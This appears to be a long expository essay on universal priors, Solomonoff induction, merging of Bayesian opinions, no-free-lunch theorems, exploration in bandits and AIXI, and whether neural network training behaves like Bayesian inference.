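The *Treatise* states that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. A preference for short programs doesn't prevent this, because the choice of machine determines which hypotheses are short. Any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually favour the shorter ones anyway, since at most a million programs can each have a probability of one in a million or more. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Leike and Hutter found in 2015 that for learners that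 choose actions, any policy can be optimal on some machine.

### Can a defender narrow the choice?

One defence is that nobody would use such machines. The *Treatise* calls these cases pathological and assumes that any two natural machines have a short translator between them, though it concedes that "natural" has no rigorous definition. One could define a natural machine as one with a short translator to an agreed reference machine, but this requires deciding which reference machine is natural.

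*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone settle on one machine as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. They could still write programs in any language and could pick a machine on which interpreters for those languages are short. This would help researchers compare results. But learners who adopt the same machine have the same prior, so their agreement gives no information about learners with different priors.

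*Realism about the external world* adopts a stricter policy, accepting only predictions that hold on every universal machine. This removes the arbitrary choice of machine, but also rules out nearly every prediction about short strings. Averaging over machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a lemma by Leike and Hutter according to which mixing a universal prior with another prior that a program can approximate from below gives another universal prior, and a critic can still ask why the learner chose that prior.

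The best reply may be that the constants are small compared with the data. Even a million-bit translator is only 125 kilobytes, less than most photographs. But only evidence that favours one hypothesis over another counts towards the million bits, and a month-long experiment may supply only a few bits of such evidence.

### Neth's dilemma

No algorithm can compute the universal prior. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will print something later. Defenders usually answer that we can approximate the prior, for example by limiting the length and running time of programs.

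In 2022, the philosopher Sven Neth argued that this answer undermines the appeal to convergence. His argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, which applies to any learner whose forecasts a computer can calculate. Before each toss, a program calculates the learner's forecast and chooses the outcome she considers less likely, or heads if there is a tie. For Ann, who began with a flat prior, this produces heads, tails, heads, tails and so on forever. She gives the actual outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, never more than 1/2, so she never learns a pattern that a very short program could print. A more sophisticated learner would learn the alternation, but the same method produces another computable sequence for her, and she never gives its next outcome a probability above 1/2 either. Every computable learner therefore gives probability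 zero to some computable sequence.

Two approximations to the universal prior can rule out different sequences. If Quinn gives positive probability to the sequence that defeats Pat, absolute continuity fails, and by Nielsen and Stewart's theorem she must give some probability to their opinions polarising. On that sequence, she becomes almost certain of each outcome before it happens, while Pat never gives it a probability above a half. A defender must therefore choose between universal priors, which are sure to merge but which nobody can use, and usable approximations, which may disagree for ever. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore merging, but it would build in assumptions about the world that the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

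One reply is that the universal prior is still the learner's real prior and the approximation is only a tool for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical system can have a prior it could never compute. A more modest reply is that the sequences that defeat an approximation may be rare. If Pat's approximation covers every program that runs within a generous time limit, only a slower program can produce the sequence that defeats him. It seems reasonable to assume that he won't meet such a sequence, but that is still an assumption about the world.

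Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much error an approximation can add. If its log loss, averaged over all processes according to the universal prior, exceeds the exact learner's by at most η bits, the average extra squared error is only of order η. For a single process of complexity K, however, the total error can be of order K + η × 2^K. If η is 0.001, the second term is about 1 for a 10-bit process, 1,000 for a 20-bit process and a million for a 30-bit one.

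Their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose that a certain opening has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and that after it the approximation forecasts fifty-fifty 1,000 times, regardless of the evidence. This adds at most 0.001 bits to its average loss. But in a process that always begins with that opening, all 1,000 forecasts are useless. Li and Teng think this may help explain why language models can do well on benchmarks but poorly on rare tasks. Putnam's argument implies that no computable learner can keep η finite forever, so for real systems these figures apply only over a limited number of observations.

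Universal methods can also be slow to run. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) discuss a universal method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It takes at most 2^L times as long as the best specialised program, where L is that program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^30. They see reducing this factor as the purpose of learning.

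### Adding hypotheses along the way

A learner could begin with a short list of hypotheses and extend it, instead of approximating a prior over everything. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines several such schemes by Wenmackers and Romeijn. In one, the learner reserves an unspecified amount of probability for a "catch-all" of hypotheses that nobody has formulated yet, and each new hypothesis takes its prior from this reserve. In another, she has no reserve, so she gives a new hypothesis whatever posterior she likes and scales down the posteriors of the others.

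Sterkenburg and de Heide show that these schemes don't guarantee convergence to the truth, even when the truth is on the learner's list of hypotheses. Convergence can fail when the learner keeps receiving new false hypotheses that fit the old data perfectly. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the learner's list includes that hypothesis. Before every toss, someone proposes that the results so far were inevitable and that all later tosses will land tails. If the learner gives each proposal a posterior of 0.5, her probability for heads never rises above 0.35.

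Under their fix, the learner treats a new hypothesis as if it had assigned the past observations the same probability that she did, so it gets no credit for fitting old data. She also limits the total prior probability she gives to new hypotheses. She then converges to the true hypothesis once someone proposes it. The drawback is that a new theory gets no credit even for explaining a century of existing records.

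The universal prior treats new hypotheses differently. According to the *Treatise*, a new hypothesis gets the weight of 2^−K that it would have had from the beginning, along with full credit for predicting the old data. A hypothesis with the data written into it gains nothing, because it must be about as long as the data's shortest description. After 1,000 tosses of the 70% coin, the hypothesis that this exact record was inevitable fits the record about 880 bits better than the true hypothesis does, but it also takes about 880 bits to write down. This remedy requires program lengths, which depend on the choice of machine.

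Sterkenburg and de Heide set aside the question of where new hypotheses come from. The answer greatly affects how fast learners converge, since two open-minded learners with the same data may converge years apart if one thinks of the right hypothesis first.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in their best-known form in 1996, seem to imply that no learning algorithm is better than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who eats oatmeal every morning and guesses beforehand whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. An algorithm has to specify a guess for each of the seven records of earlier mornings that the person might have on waking, so there are 128 possible algorithms. Each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three,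 two in three and three in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error rate of one half.

The same holds for classification. If oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, there are eight kinds. Suppose the learner has tasted six and must classify the other two. There are four ways to label those two, and every algorithm gets half the labels wrong on average across them. Wolpert's version counts only errors on cases the learner has not seen.

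The result depends on giving every possible labelling the same weight. This uniform prior treats each observation as a fair coin toss, so past observations carry no information about future ones. Critics therefore objected that the theorems describe a universe in which nobody can learn anything. Wolpert never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice, but he replied that anyone who prefers another distribution must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has not justified the uniform one either, which seems fair.

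They defend a weaker claim that needs no such assumption. Any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In Putnam's construction, for example, the alternating tosses that defeat Ann are easy for a learner who expects alternation. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias. But many standard methods also take a model as an input, and they provably do well relative to whichever model the user supplies. Cross-validation, for example, tests candidates on data held back from training and chooses the one that does best, which is more sensible than choosing the one that does worst. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out that this kind of justification doesn't show that any particular model is good.

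Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the no free lunch theorems may not restrict machine learning in practice, because real problems don't resemble a uniform sample. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings can be compressed by more than ten bits, but incompressible data are very uncommon in practice. They also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses is enough to learn from simple data, and that the biases of neural networks suit the problems people care about. If so, a single broad bias could work in many domains. But a learner that can learn from simple data may still learn slowly. Pat also prefers short programs, but with his password machine he needs about a thousand tosses to recognise a two-headed coin.

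## What if the learner chooses what it observes?

Nearly all the learners so far have had no influence over what they observe. Ann and Bob watch the same coin, and their beliefs don't affect how it lands. The merging theorems rely on this, because they compare two learners' probabilities for a single shared sequence of observations. A learner who acts on her beliefs may never make the observations that would correct them.

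### Two options

Suppose Pat and Quinn each choose between two options in every round. Option A pays a dollar half the time, and both know this. Option B pays a dollar 90% of the time, but neither knows that. Pat's prior for B's rate is Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 0.3, and Quinn's is Beta(6, 4), with a mean of 0.6. Each always chooses the option they expect to pay more in that round.

Pat never tries B, so his estimate of B stays at 0.3, and he earns an average of 50 cents a round when he could earn 90. Quinn starts with B and gives it up only if its failures ever outnumber its payoffs by three, which has a 1 in 729 chance of happening. Otherwise she keeps choosing B, and her estimate approaches 0.9.

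Pat's prior is weak, equivalent to only ten imaginary tries, and it rules nothing out. If he had watched Quinn's results, he would have come to prefer B after about six tries on average. His predictions about what he does see are also correct, because A pays half the time, as he expects. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that if a Bayesian agent gives the true environment a positive prior probability, its estimate of how well its own course of action will turn out converges to the truth. The guarantee doesn't extend to actions the agent never takes.

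### Patience is not enough

Pat looks only at the current round and ignores that trying B could help him choose better later. Suppose he now takes the future into account, valuing each payoff at 95% of the same payoff one round earlier. All future rounds together then count 19 times as much as the current one.

One try of B costs him 20 cents in expected payoff. He thinks there is a 9% chance that B is better than A. Even if a single try revealed B's exact rate, he would expect that knowledge to earn him only 0.66 cents a round, or about 13 cents over the whole future. So he still never tries B, which is the right choice given his beliefs.

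A learner can also try the better option and then abandon it. Ann, with her flat prior and the same patience, expects B to pay half the time and starts with it because she might learn something. If B fails three times in a row, her estimate falls to 0.2. Another try would then cost 30 cents and be worth at most 12, so she switches to A. She learns nothing about B from trying A, so she never goes back. The chance that she settles on the worse option this way is at least one in a thousand.

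The economist Michael Rothschild discovered this problem while studying how shops set prices. His paper *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) modelled a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how well the product will sell at each one. He showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to learn the demand eventually. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result beyond the case of two options with yes-or-no payoffs.

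The result depends on the learner valuing later payoffs less than earlier ones. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites F. P. Kelly's 1981 proof that learning is complete without such discounting. But with any fixed discount, a long enough run of failures will make a learner like Ann stop.

### AIXI and the fear of disaster

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each round it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It weights every computable environment by the universal prior and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards. No computer could run it, but researchers have used it as a theoretical standard for general intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent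 has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior.

The choice of machine behind the universal prior adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss of a learner who only predicts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this choice can harm a learner who acts far more.

Their main construction starts with any computable policy, such as "always choose A". They add a hypothesis that the world behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but that the agent's reward is zero forever once it deviates. They call the resulting prior dogmatic because the agent follows the policy to avoid this zero-reward "hell".

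Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the hell hypothesis over the ordinary universal prior. Values range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward in every future round. Trying B is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.01, because it yields reward only if the hell hypothesis is false. Staying with A is worth about 0.5. The agent therefore stays with A, where both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the odds are still 100 to 1 after a million rounds.

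The same construction can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose expected reward stays above a chosen level, however low. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior can make it get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The threat of hell fails if the agent cares only about the next reward, because hell removes only the rewards after that.

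Requiring short translators between machines would not exclude such priors. With odds of 100 to 1, the translator from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one needs only about seven bits, and that small difference can halve every future reward the agent receives.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Leike and Hutter use these priors to re-examine the claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that every policy has this property. For any two policies, there is a computable environment that gives the first policy the maximum reward forever, and the second nothing, once their choices first differ.

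In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the scorer uses AIXI's own prior, but a dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under a different one. There is also a prior under which doing nothing scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

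An earlier result by Laurent Orseau applies to every prior that includes all computable environments, so it matters even if nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind their own examples unnatural. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Orseau's result refuted the conjecture that AIXI's behaviour would eventually become optimal in any computable environment.

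Orseau's argument, as Leike presents it, begins with an environment in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while exploring leads to a long stretch with no reward and then back to the start. An agent that explored forever would keep getting almost nothing when it could get 0.5. The agent always assigns this environment at least some minimum probability, so it can't keep judging that exploration is worth the lost reward, and it eventually stops exploring. A second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on exploring leads to a reward of 1 in every round. The agent has seen the same things in both environments, so it keeps taking the safe action and misses half the available reward forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

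### Making the learner explore

The obvious remedy is to make the learner try each option now and then, whatever she believes. Suppose Pat has to choose B in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. There is a 59% chance that the first five tries all pay, in which case he prefers B after round 16. Even if he is unlucky at first, his estimate of B must eventually approach 0.9 because the forced tries never end. They also become so rare that they would barely lower his average payoff if B were worse. This guarantee of learning depends on the tries continuing forever. In a model with one safe and one risky option, *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) shows that, under certain conditions, the learner comes to know the risky option if and only if she spends an unlimited amount of time on it.

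A schedule like Pat's doesn't depend on how much is left to learn. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, explores only when the information it expects to gain is above a threshold that falls over time. Each exploration lasts as many steps as the agent plans ahead (its planning horizon), because a shorter one might miss a reward that takes many steps to reach. With any universal prior, its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero, provided that its planning horizon grows more slowly than the elapsed time.

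Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Pat thinks there is a 9% probability that B is better, so he would try B about once in the first eleven rounds. A payoff on that try would raise the probability to 17%. Leike proves that if the true environment has positive prior probability, the method's expected shortfall tends to zero, even when the possible environments include all computable ones.

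A third approach is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view still consistent with the data. A standard version adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to an option's observed payoff rate, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that option. Pat knows A's rate, so A needs no bonus. He would try B about 55 times in the first 1,000 rounds even if B failed every time. This version doesn't use his prior, so a pessimistic prior can't keep him from trying B. Leike notes that optimistic agents can also approach optimal behaviour in general environments.

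Learners who use these methods may still gather quite different data. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) compares the methods when two options are equally good. The optimistic learner ends up dividing her tries evenly between the two. With Thompson sampling, the split can be arbitrarily uneven, so one learner may know a great deal about an option that another has hardly tried. Neither loses any payoff, but the second would be less prepared for a new problem that depended on that option.

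Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. In a variant of one of Leike's examples, a safe option always gives a reward of 0.99, and one of a hundred other options always gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Thompson sampling tries about 50 wrong options on average before finding the best one, and then takes nearly 5,000 rounds to make up the loss. A Bayesian who plans less far ahead than that does better to keep taking the safe option, and so never learns which option is best.

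### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these remedies are much more attractive if the learner can recover from a bad choice. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 in every round, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the learner can't go back. Whichever door she opens first could lead to 0 reward forever, and no method of exploration removes that risk.

Leike therefore assumes recoverability. Roughly, if a learner acts as badly as possible for t rounds and then switches to the best policy, it must be able to recover nearly all the value still available, with the loss tending to zero as t grows. Under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, he proves that Thompson sampling's total shortfall, divided by the number of rounds, tends to zero. Ordinary Bayesian agents can also do well in some narrower problems. If an environment has finitely many states, the agent can always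 get from any state to any other, and it plans further and further ahead, its behaviour approaches the optimum without any added exploration.

Without recoverability, a guarantee of eventually optimal behaviour can be harmful. Once a learner is in a trap, every action is equally bad, so whatever she does counts as optimal. To satisfy the guarantee in every environment, she must test each possible trap in case it leads to something valuable. Leike and Hutter observe that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Pat would be sensible to refuse B if it might kill him, even though his refusal looks foolish when a failure costs him half a dollar.

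### Evidence per observation

A learner who chooses her observations can also learn much faster than one who doesn't. Suppose a drug works above some dose between 0 and 1, and each test shows without error whether a given dose is enough. If she always tests the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still lie, she narrows that range to a millionth in 20 tests. With doses chosen at random, it would take about two million tests.

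The best experiment is rarely so obvious, and which one looks worthwhile depends on the prior. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, the chance that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half of all customers buy in either case, so sales at that price provide no evidence about which curve is correct. If the seller starts by giving the second curve a probability of 2/3 and always maximises expected revenue from the next customer, she charges 1. She learns nothing from the sales, so she charges 1 for ever, although the best price is 0.78 on the first curve and 1.33 on the second.

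Prices near 1 are almost as uninformative. Suppose the second curve is correct, and two sellers give it probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. The first charges 1.02 and gains an average of 0.00045 bits of evidence from the next customer. The second charges 1.19 and gains 0.043 bits, about 94 times as much. Their priors differ by only two bits, which 46 customers at the second seller's price would provide. If both sellers watched the same customers, this difference would soon stop mattering. But when each sets her own price, the first seller has the worse prior and also collects evidence far more slowly, which matters most when customers are rare. Her price may even drift to 1, where she would stop learning altogether. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller can avoid this by charging only prices at which the two curves' predictions differ by at least some fixed amount. Her probability for the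 correct curve then approaches 1 exponentially fast.

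## Is a learning algorithm the same thing as a prior?

The convergence theorems assume learners that update by Bayes' rule, which most machine-learning systems do not do. A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, and the way it combines them with the input is called the network's architecture. Training usually starts from random weights and uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a few examples at a time and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on them. Nobody writes down a prior, so the theorems are relevant to neural networks only if differences between learning algorithms work like differences between priors, which was the second premise of the argument about superintelligence.

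### A prior made of random weights

A network small enough to check by hand shows where a prior could come from. It predicts whether a lamp is on from the positions of two switches, x1 and x2, each 0 for down or 1 for up. It computes w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + b and predicts "on" if the result is above zero. Suppose w1, w2 and b each start at −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which makes 27 possible settings. Twelve of them predict "off" for every combination of switch positions, and four always predict "on". The other eleven each produce a different rule, such as "on if both switches are up". Before training, the network therefore has a prior over functions that gives "always off" a 44% chance, "always on" a 15% chance and each of the eleven other rules a 4% chance.

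Two switches allow 16 rules, so three have probability zero. Two of these are the ways to wire a staircase light so that flipping either switch always changes the lamp. This network could not learn either rule from any amount of data, though a network with another layer can compute both.

Now suppose the lamp is on when both switches are up and off when both are down. One way to learn from these two observations is to draw settings at random until one fits both. Four of the 27 settings fit, and they compute four different rules, so each rule has a 1/4 chance of being the result. Researchers call this method Guess and Check, and its chance of producing each rule is exactly that rule's Bayesian posterior probability.

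*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the prior of a full-sized network in the same way, as the probability that random weights make it compute a given function. Some functions are vastly more probable than others, and the probable ones tend to be simple. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) finds that this probability is at most about 2^(−aK), where K is the function's complexity. When the initial weights are small, a is about 1, as in the universal prior. Larger initial weights bring a below 1, the preference for simple functions weakens, and the network does worse on new examples. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have different priors.

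### Does training follow the posterior?

Guess and Check is too slow for real tasks, because the average number of draws it needs is one divided by the fraction of settings that fit the data. SGD is much faster, but it could favour quite different functions.

To find out, Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run started from new random weights and stopped once the network labelled all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images. A network of this size could in principle produce any of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings. For comparison, they estimated the Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian process, a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks and approximate for wide ones.

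The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Each one's probabilities under SGD and the posterior were typically within a factor of ten of each other, although the average labelling had a probability of only 10^−30. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The two methods also gave fairly similar results for convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. On the digits, the match became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 images to 20,000.

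Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the network's inductive bias exists before training starts. They suggest that so many weight settings compute the probable functions that SGD is likely to reach one. But the training method also made a difference. With Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, raising the number of examples per step from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, even though the prior and the data stayed the same. The experiments don't cover optimisers that get stuck, because the researchers discarded every run that failed to fit the training images.

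### Where the match breaks down

The match was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training labels with random ones. The average error was then 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for SGD. The labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's.

Direct comparisons of SGD with Guess and Check have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that Guess and Check does about as well as SGD on new examples. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that it does worse, and that widening the network helps SGD but hardly affects Guess and Check. Guess and Check takes so much computation that the study could use no more than 32 training examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used a faster method from statistical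 physics to estimate how Guess and Check would do with 30, 300 and 600 examples, and found that the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the data grew. This suggests that the optimiser's bias can wash out too, at least in the small networks tested, where every weight was +1 or −1. But the optimiser mattered most when there were few examples, and a learner's speed depends on how well it does with few examples.

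The theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. It proves that, for a certain class of networks, Guess and Check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well in such cases. But in one version of the same model, making the network deeper improves Guess and Check until it is perfect.

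In his 2025 thesis, Mingard reports that a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs was about as accurate overall as its Bayesian counterpart, but was right about different images. On two of them, the Bayesian version was wrong about 75% of the time and the trained network about 5%. He attributes the difference to feature learning. The early layers of a network turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. In very wide networks, the features hardly change during training, so the prior predicts the result well. Other networks develop new features. In one test on handwritten digits, a network needed about 1,000 features to fit the training data if they stayed at their random initial values, but only 20 if it could train them.

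Training can also produce a result closer to an average of the posterior than to a random draw from it. In another of Mingard's tests, which used large initial weights, single draws from the posterior mislabelled 41% of handwritten digits. The trained network mislabelled about 10%, as a majority vote among many draws would have.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) treat it as a useful starting assumption that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, but they think this is probably false for real networks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) defend a more limited claim in *Almost Bayesian*. They argue that, with reasonable settings, SGD eventually settles into a distribution close to a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power, as in SafeBayes. This distribution also depends on which weights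 SGD can reach from its current weights, a restriction that a Bayesian learner doesn't have.

### A proven gap between two architectures

Even if a prior described every network perfectly, some priors would suit a given task far better than others. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in its input. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every connection, and a wide enough one can imitate any convolutional network. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that a fully connected network can still need far more data than a convolutional one.

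In their main example, the input is a list of 2d numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the label is whether the squares of the first d numbers add up to more than the squares of the last d. A fully connected network trained by SGD from normally distributed initial weights needs on the order of at least d² examples to get its error below a certain fixed level. The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs to reach that level does not depend on d.

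The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose we rotate all the inputs, so that each new number is a mixture of the old ones. The fully connected network performs just as well, because its initial weights are distributed the same way in every direction and SGD treats all directions alike. It therefore learns every rotated version of the task at the same speed, and the data must determine which version it learns. The versions differ in at least about d²/2 independent ways, and each label supplies at most one bit, so the network needs on the order of d² labels. The convolutional architecture rules out nearly all of the rotated versions in advance.

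Li and colleagues give figures for a related problem, in which the learner sees a weighted sum of the squares instead of a yes-or-no label. With 1,000 inputs, a fully connected network of this kind needs at least 451,000 examples to guarantee a squared error 90% lower than that of always guessing zero, while a convolutional network needs at most 1,000 examples.

Adam adjusts each weight at its own pace, so it does not treat all directions alike, and these results therefore do not cover it. For Adam, the proven gap is smaller and is for a different task. A row of d pixels is black except for two white ones, and the learner has to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network trained with Adam needs at least d/10 examples to get its error rate down to a quarter. A convolutional network that fits nine examples has at least a 99% chance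 of making no errors.

These gaps are compatible with the second premise. An exact Bayesian whose prior favoured no direction would also need on the order of d² examples in the first task, because the proof uses only the symmetry. But the gaps count against ignoring such differences when predicting learning speed. Both networks can represent the right rule, yet the ratio of the number of examples they need grows without limit as the input gets larger.

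### What a prior leaves out

Learners can also differ in ways unrelated to their priors. For example, an optimiser can get stuck. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and outputs w × x when that is positive and zero otherwise. All the inputs are positive and the correct output is always x, so w should be 1. If w starts at 0.5, SGD raises it to 1. If w starts at −0.5, the output is zero for every input and the gradient is zero too, so SGD never changes w. The two networks have the same architecture and draw their initial weights from the same distribution, so they have the same prior. A Bayesian with that prior would find the right value from one example, but the second network never will, however much data it gets. Large networks rarely fail so completely, because some of their many units will start with nonzero outputs.

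A learner may also have enough evidence but too little computing power. A good cipher can turn a secret 128-bit key into an endless stream of 0s and 1s that looks random. A Bayesian who started out considering every key equally likely would almost certainly identify the right one after 140 bits of the stream. But there are 2^128 keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody knows a much faster method for the best ciphers. A real learner will therefore keep giving the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, and a longer stream won't help, because the first 140 bits were already enough to identify the key.

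Limited memory has a similar effect. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a learner remembers only the last 100 tosses and uses the frequency of heads among them as its forecast. The forecast will typically be off by about 0.05, whether the learner has seen a thousand tosses or a billion.

Forgetting can make the order of the data matter. Suppose a learner moves its forecast 5% of the way towards each new result. After 500 heads followed by 500 tails, it is almost certain of tails, but if the tails come first, it ends up almost certain of heads. Ann would forecast 0.5 in both cases. Neural networks have a similar problem when they train on one task after another, because the new training can overwrite weights that the earlier task depended on.

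Anything that produces a forecast after every possible history behaves like a Bayesian with some prior over sequences, so a defender of the second premise could say that all these learners have priors. That rescues the second premise, but the first then fails. For example, the forgetful learner forecasts like a Bayesian who is certain that the coin will eventually land the same way every time, since each head makes the next one more likely and the effect of old tails fades. Ann gives that event probability zero, so absolute continuity fails in both directions and the merging theorems don't apply.

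### Earlier data as a prior

In Bayesian learning, the posterior from one set of data can serve as the prior for the next. Training a network on earlier tasks can do something similar, since the network then starts the next task from learned weights rather than random ones.

Suppose Ann has tossed many coins from one mint, and nearly all of them landed heads about 70% of the time. She might start the next coin with a prior worth 100 imaginary tosses, 70 of them heads. If the coin is typical, her estimate will be right from the start. If it lands heads only 10% of the time, she will learn as slowly as Bob did.

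Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks to find initial weights from which it can learn a new task quickly. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which a network that started from such weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture needed about 20,000 when it started from random weights.

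Researchers can use meta-learning to give a network a prior of their choice. They write down the prior, draw many tasks from it, and meta-train the network on them. The network's initial weights then encode the prior, and a few steps of gradient descent serve as the update. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths, who also worked on the 2025 study, used this method to distil a Bayesian prior over languages into a network. The network could then learn linguistic patterns from a few examples.

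Bencomo and colleagues tested whether learned initial weights could make up for differences in architecture. They meta-trained 430 networks with four architectures: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs, and transformers. LSTMs read their input piece by piece and keep a running memory, while transformers compare all parts of the input with one another. Meta-training learned the initial weights and also how far and in which direction each weight moves during training. Each meta-trained network then took a single training step on a new task, while the comparison networks started from random weights and took up to 200 steps.

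The first task was to work out a rule, such as "red and square", from a few labelled pictures of objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern. The second used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. The network saw five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, then had to classify new examples of them, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.05. The table gives accuracies on the first task with five pictures per rule and on Omniglot, after either 200 steps from random weights or one step from learned weights.

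| Architecture | Rules, random weights | Rules, learned weights | Omniglot, random weights | Omniglot, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.635 | 0.823 | 0.285 | 0.753 |
| Convolutional | 0.717 | 0.842 | 0.736 | 0.949 |
| LSTM | 0.715 | 0.849 | 0.083 | 0.260 |
| Transformer | 0.716 | 0.858 | 0.119 | 0.896 |

On the rules, learned weights improved every architecture and more than halved the spread between them. Their advantage shrank with more data, as one would expect if they act like a prior. It was 0.13 to 0.19 with five pictures and 0.07 to 0.10 with fifteen.

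On Omniglot, the transformer did little better than guessing with random weights, but with learned weights it did much better than a convolutional network with random weights. Bencomo and colleagues say that the gap between architectures narrowed considerably. This is true of three of the four architectures, whose range shrank from 0.62 to 0.20, but the LSTM remained so far behind that the range across all four did not narrow.

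The choice of earlier data also mattered. When the networks meta-trained on 12 ancient alphabets instead of all 30 available, the transformer's accuracy fell from 0.896 to 0.554, while the convolutional network's fell only from 0.949 to 0.898. Both networks did almost as well with five European alphabets as with the full set. Using more alphabets evidently didn't make up for using unsuitable ones, though a suitable architecture partly did.

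The third task was to infer a remainder function from noisy examples. With a modulus of 7, the correct output for 23 is 2, the remainder when 23 is divided by 7. Networks meta-trained on odd moduli up to 39 did well on even moduli in the same range. With 20 examples, their average squared error was between 0.9 and 2.5, compared with 5 to 35 for networks trained for ten steps from random weights.

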